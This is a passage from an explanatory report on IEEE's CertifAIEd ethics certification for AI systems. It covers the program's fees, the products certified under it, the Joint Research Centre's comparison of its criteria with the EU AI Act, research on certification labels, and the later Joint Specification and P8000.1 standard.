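A non-member who studies alone therefore pays $1,448 for the professional certification. Training partners set their own prices for live courses. To attract assessors to the new licence, IEEE SA offered six free months to those who held the Lead Assessor credential on 1 February 2026, and another six if they passed the master-level course.

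The fees for companies are low by the standards of corporate compliance, but they exclude the assessor's charges and the staff time needed to produce something like Vienna's 150 pages. For a small company, those are probably the larger costs.

IEEE SA states that a basic assessment does "not meet the requirements" of certification and presents it as a step towards full certification. It could be useful to a start-up that cannot yet afford certification. But customers may confuse the two, because both labels carry the IEEE and CertifAIEd names and few buyers will know that "certified" involves a separate certifier while "assessed" may rest on one person's review. IEEE SA's list of steps for the cheaper option does not include a second reviewer or a minimum score that a product must reach before it can use the logo.

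### Digicust and LG's ThinQ ON

At least two products besides Vienna's email system have received full certification. One is customs clearance software from Digicust, an Austrian start-up. TÜV SÜD assessed it over about a year and finished in summer 2024. This was TÜV SÜD's first assessment under the scheme. TÜV SÜD considers ethics highly relevant to customs work because errors could let unsafe goods into a country, which makes Digicust a more demanding case than Vienna. However, TÜV SÜD's October announcement did not give the product's risk level, its scores or the number of criteria (TÜV SÜD, 2024).

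TÜV SÜD also wrote that IEEE had derived the certification criteria from IEEE 7000-2021, the finished version of P7000, but ECPAIS completed the first three suites in December 2019, before the standard came out in 2021. The expert groups could have borrowed from its drafts, and the privacy suite came later, so the standard may have had some influence. Schabus, however, traces CertifAIEd to ECPAIS. The distinction matters to buyers because only IEEE 7000 went through IEEE's consensus procedure.

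The certificate, which IEEE SA hosts online, is narrower than the press release. It covers a product called DEXTER IDP, version 06.2024, and confirms that the product met all applicable requirements "as detailed in the assessment report issued to the submitter". Customers who want to know what those requirements were have to ask Digicust for the report. IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability for the certification, a common disclaimer that limits how far a buyer can rely on the mark if something goes wrong.

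The other product is ThinQ ON, a smart-home hub from LG Electronics. LG AI Research signed a contract with IEEE SA in mid-April 2024 and announced it that September, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner*. LG AI Research was the first assessment collaborator in Korea. It said it would give priority to products from LG companies and their global partners, and ThinQ ON is one such product.

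If LG AI Research assessed ThinQ ON, as seems likely, one part of the LG group was checking another's product, which is not third-party assessment in the usual sense. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* stresses that the association verified the result through its own independent, multi-stage review. The mark's value therefore depends on how thorough that review was and whether the reviewers looked at the product or only at documents LG had prepared.

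IEEE SA also calls ThinQ ON the world's first AI product to receive the certification. Vienna's email sorter earned its mark in 2021, before LG had joined the program, though IEEE might not count it as a product because it is an internal system. IEEE's certificate for DEXTER IDP does describe that software as a product, so LG's claim to be first is hard to defend unless ThinQ ON passed within a few months of the April 2024 contract.

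There may be other certified products, since IEEE SA keeps a product registry and companies do not have to publicise their certificates. Going by the three announced cases, the program has about a hundred listed assessors for every certified product, so most assessors have probably never taken a product through to certification. This is a problem because the scores depend so much on judgement, and assessors learn what merits a 3 largely by scoring real products and comparing their scores with other assessors'.

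It is also unclear how long a product certificate lasts. IEEE SA recommends "regular recertification" without giving an interval, and the Digicust certificate has a version number but no expiry date. Software changes often, and retraining a model can change its behaviour even when the product keeps its name. IEEE SA does not mention any renewal or withdrawal on its program pages. It still presents Vienna there as a leading example, without saying whether Wien Energie uses the version that the panel assessed in 2021.

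## How the criteria compare with EU law, and the standard meant to follow them

IEEE keeps the lower levels of its criteria private, but researchers at the European Commission have been able to read them. In January 2023 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published a review comparing eight IEEE documents with the EU's draft AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. Five of the documents were standards, some still in draft. The other three were the original December 2019 versions of the ECPAIS suites on accountability, transparency and bias. The review did not include the later privacy suite.

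The European standards bodies were about to start writing technical standards for the Act, and Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted to show them what they could reuse.

### How the suites scored

Two JRC experts read each document separately, filled in the same questionnaire and then met to agree on an assessment. They scored each document from 0 to 1 on each of the Act's requirements that it covered to a meaningful extent. These requirements apply to high-risk AI, meaning systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

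The score is roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth, so high scores are rare. A suite that covered three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score only 0.56.

| Requirement in the draft AI Act | Accountability suite | Transparency suite | Bias suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
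| Transparency and information for users | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Record keeping | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.25 | 0.25 | No score |
| Quality management system | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The accountability suite scored 0.56 because its criteria call for applicants to show that staff take an active part in running the system, do not rely on it too heavily and get an early warning when something goes wrong. The 0.06 reflects a few superficial points about whether datasets are complete and accurate.

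The suites compared fairly well with the IEEE standards in the same review, though their scores look poor. No document in the review scored higher on human oversight than the accountability suite. The transparency suite scored 0.38 on transparency, compared with 0.22 for P7001, IEEE's draft standard on that subject. The standards did better where they went into technical detail. P7001 scored 0.75 on record keeping, and P7003, the draft on algorithmic bias, scored 0.60 on data governance, compared with 0.25 for the bias suite.

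The JRC nevertheless chose IEEE 7000, P7001 and P7003 as the most relevant standards, and none of the suites. European standards bodies mainly needed detailed methods for particular subjects, whereas the suites cover nearly every requirement but none in depth. The reviewers also left out the Act's need for documents on conformity assessment, even though ECPAIS had written the suites for conformity assessment. The low scores therefore show that the suites would make weak technical standards, but they are not good evidence of how well the suites work as a checklist for assessors.

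### What the reviewers criticised

The reviewers judged about half of the accountability criteria to be repetitive, abstract, unspecific or not directly applicable to the Act's requirements. They also could not see why the suite gave particular duties to particular parties.

They objected to undefined terms in the transparency suite, such as "adequate", "desirable performance" and "be mindful of". They also found little there on explainability, meaning methods for showing how a model reached its output. They thought this was understandable in a text from 2019 but took it as a sign that the suite might need updating.

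The reviewers found that the accountability scale appeared "subjective" and left the result to individual evaluators, and that the transparency suite had few instructions for assigning scores. They had seen criteria that the public cannot, which makes their criticism stronger. They found more detail at the third level of the accountability suite, but much of it was recommended rather than mandatory, so IEEE's withholding of detail does not fully explain why the public tables are vague.

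The reviewers liked the bias suite's requirements for adapting a system to each new setting but found its treatment of datasets superficial, a serious gap because models pick up much of their bias from training data. They also wanted guidance on choosing bias metrics and thresholds, and more concrete evidence such as confusion matrices, tables that count a model's right and wrong answers by type. With separate matrices for men and women, an assessor could see whether a lender's model wrongly rejects women more often than men.

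Several facts limit what can be concluded from the review. The suites predate the Commission's proposal by 16 months, and the reviewers wrote that any substantial overlap should count as very positive. They scored the suites against a draft that EU lawmakers were still negotiating. IEEE released the CertifAIEd process only after the JRC's analysis. The reviewers expected that process to address some of their points and suggested a future review of the complete material.

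Ethics profiling meets at least one of the reviewers' requests, for a way to match the criteria to a particular system. The scoring problem remains, at least in the public editions of 2022.

### What a mark is worth under the AI Act

A CertifAIEd mark does not establish that a system complies with the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, if a company follows the standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a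 "presumption of conformity").

The CertifAIEd criteria have not gone through any of these steps. IEEE is not a European standards organisation, and the criteria are not an IEEE standard. European bodies could still borrow from them. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, have agreements that make it easy for Europe to adopt their standards, and Soler Garrido and colleagues thought similar arrangements with IEEE were possible.

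The criteria would need a lot of work first. They have the advantage of dealing with harm to people, whereas the JRC complains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI. But a harmonised standard also has to state clear, verifiable requirements and take account of current technology, including systems that contain general-purpose AI models. The JRC warns that a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive", and its reviewers had found many of the ECPAIS criteria abstract.

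A company with a mark must therefore still put its high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment. It could reuse much of its Case for Ethics, because the evidence the suites require broadly matches the Act's rules on technical documentation and quality management. This would save work but give the company no legal protection. The high-risk requirements do not apply to most AI systems, probably including Vienna's email sorter.

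The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into products that already need third-party assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until the duties apply, buyers of high-risk systems cannot count on a legally required assessment, so voluntary marks can play a larger role.

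In its November 2024 announcement, IEEE SA described a newer document, the Joint Specification, as following "the recommendations of the 2024 EU AI Act". For high-risk systems, the Act contains binding requirements, not recommendations. IEEE SA did not claim that following the specification would give a presumption of conformity.

### Whether certificates inform buyers

Because the mark has no legal force, its value depends on what buyers can learn from it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven programs, including ECPAIS, which was still under development. It presents certification as a remedy for sellers knowing much more than buyers. A single customer can hardly tell whether a system is biased, because bias shows only over many cases, and nobody outside the company can see how thoroughly it tested the system.

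In their account, certificates can fail in two ways. The certificate may be inaccurate because the product does not meet the criteria, or the product may meet the criteria without achieving the program's goal. For the online shop's chatbot, the certificate would be inaccurate if nobody responded when customers pressed the "speak to a person" button. The program would miss its goal if the shop's notice met the criterion but customers still thought they were talking to a person.

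Cihon and colleagues recommended keeping certificates accurate through repeated assessment by independent assessors who collect their own evidence. CertifAIEd is weak on this point because its main evidence is a document the applicant writes. Cihon and colleagues also thought ECPAIS should have separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias. Separate marks would have made the narrow scope of the Vienna assessment obvious.

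The paper does not offer a conclusive assessment of ECPAIS, but it rates third-party certification of AI systems in general as "medium" for feasibility and for achieving its goals. Its rating for accuracy, which matters most to buyers, is unclear because the text says "medium" and the table says "high". Certification of individuals is rated "low" for both accuracy and achieving its goals, partly because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date quickly. IEEE's later certificate for professionals partly addresses this by expiring after three years.

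Cihon and colleagues cite encouraging studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. In these studies, certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. But these are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to seek certification.

A more recent comparison, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to CertifAIEd. It rated ten instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards and labels, and gave CertifAIEd "strong" for measurement, assurance and credibility, but only "partial" for its signal to the market. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, had a strong market signal. The "strong" for measurement is hard to reconcile with the JRC's complaint about subjective scoring. I would give the JRC more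 weight, since its experts had the suites themselves while Papakonstantinou and colleagues relied on public sources.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also found that none of the ten instruments requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They point to SOC 2, an audit of how service companies protect customer data, as an example of how to make certificates matter. SOC 2 spread without a legal requirement because large corporate buyers began to demand it from suppliers. Vienna or another public body could likewise demand CertifAIEd certification in its tenders.

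Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results, and neither of the two described here tested the CertifAIEd mark. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people and reported that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. In *In seal we trust?* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least.

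If the issuer's reputation matters this much, the CertifAIEd mark will probably work better with engineers and corporate buyers, who are likely to know IEEE, than with the general public. A label can also raise trust without making people better informed, and it would do harm if it made them trust good and bad systems equally. A more useful experiment would test whether people who see the label choose the better product.

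### The Joint Specification and graded ratings

IEEE then moved from a single mark towards ratings of how well a system does on each principle. On 21 November 2024 it announced Joint Specification V1.0 with three partners: VDE, the German electrical engineering association; Positive AI, a French association of companies; and IRT SystemX, a French research institute. They combined CertifAIEd with Positive AI's framework and an existing VDE specification, and intended the result as the basis for an "AI Trust label".

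The CertifAIEd mark does not show the assessor's scores. The Joint Specification instead grades a system on six principles.

The VDE specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), shows how such grading can work. It breaks five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability) into specific questions and describes what an assessor should find at each level of the answer. One question is whether the developer has documented where its data came from. The top level requires structured data sheets that record who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it afterwards. A developer with only general information gets a lower level, and one with no documentation gets the lowest. Two assessors are much more likely to agree on which of these levels applies than on whether a product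 "meets" or "sustains" a baseline.

Grades also let a buyer who cares most about privacy compare products on privacy. But the VDE specification sets no minimum, so a product with poor grades could still carry the label. Buyers or governments would have to decide what is good enough, and many consumers would probably notice the label and ignore the grades.

The label's level of support is unclear. IEEE SA said that MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, had used the Joint Specification in developing its own quality standards. But on its main page about trustworthy AI, VDE now promotes its own specification, its AIQ quality mark and the MISSION KI standard, without mentioning the Joint Specification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see the Joint Specification as progress but question whether companies have enough incentive to adopt it and whether it can work at scale.

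### IEEE P8000.1

The partners gave the Joint Specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard, P8000.1. Jean-Philippe Faure, who led the work on the specification, chairs the working group. The standard would produce seven separate scores, one for each of the specification's six principles and one for accountability. The scores would cover the same seven areas as the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

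| Theme | CertifAIEd | Joint Specification | P8000.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Own suite | Graded | Scored |
| Privacy | Own suite | Graded | Scored |
| Bias and fairness | Own suite | Graded | Scored |
| Accountability | Own suite | No separate grade | Scored |
| Human oversight | Part of the accountability and privacy suites | Graded | Scored |
| Technical robustness and safety | No suite | Graded | Scored |
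| Effects on society and the environment | No suite | Graded | Scored |

The project's scope has widened. *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*, the version IEEE authorised in September 2025, listed transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, which are essentially the four CertifAIEd themes. IEEE reported that the working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026, and scheduled another meeting of the group for 28 May. On 4 June IEEE approved a revised authorisation, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness*, which also names robustness, safety and human oversight, and covers components as well as complete systems. The group may have wanted the authorisation to match what it had already drafted.

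IEEE still lists P8000.1 as an active project, so it has not yet published the standard. The draft has to pass a wider ballot, and IEEE SA's Standards Board has to approve it. If that happens, IEEE will have a basis for certification that has been through its consensus procedure, unlike the ECPAIS suites. Organisations rather than individuals vote on projects of this type, so small charities and independent academics may again find it hard to take part.

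According to IEEE, assessors will be able to select criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This is reasonable for a worldwide standard, but it makes scores harder to compare. Fairness scores from two countries might be based on different criteria, so a buyer would need to know which ones each assessor used.

P8000.1 would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. Buyers could easily confuse it with the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, a separate document on a similar subject that European standards bodies have been working on since March 2024. If the Commission accepts the DIN document and cites it in the Official Journal, companies could rely on it for that presumption.

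The new standard could do anything from adding a label to CertifAIEd to replacing its current suites. IEEE SA said in 2024 that it would bring the planned label to market by expanding CertifAIEd, and the working group intends P8000.1 to underpin a rating service and certification program. Neither source includes a plan for existing certificates or assessors. Current assessors would probably need new training, because the four suites do not prepare them to score technical robustness or environmental effects. Vienna's email sorter would need to be assessed on the six principles besides accountability to get a full set of scores.
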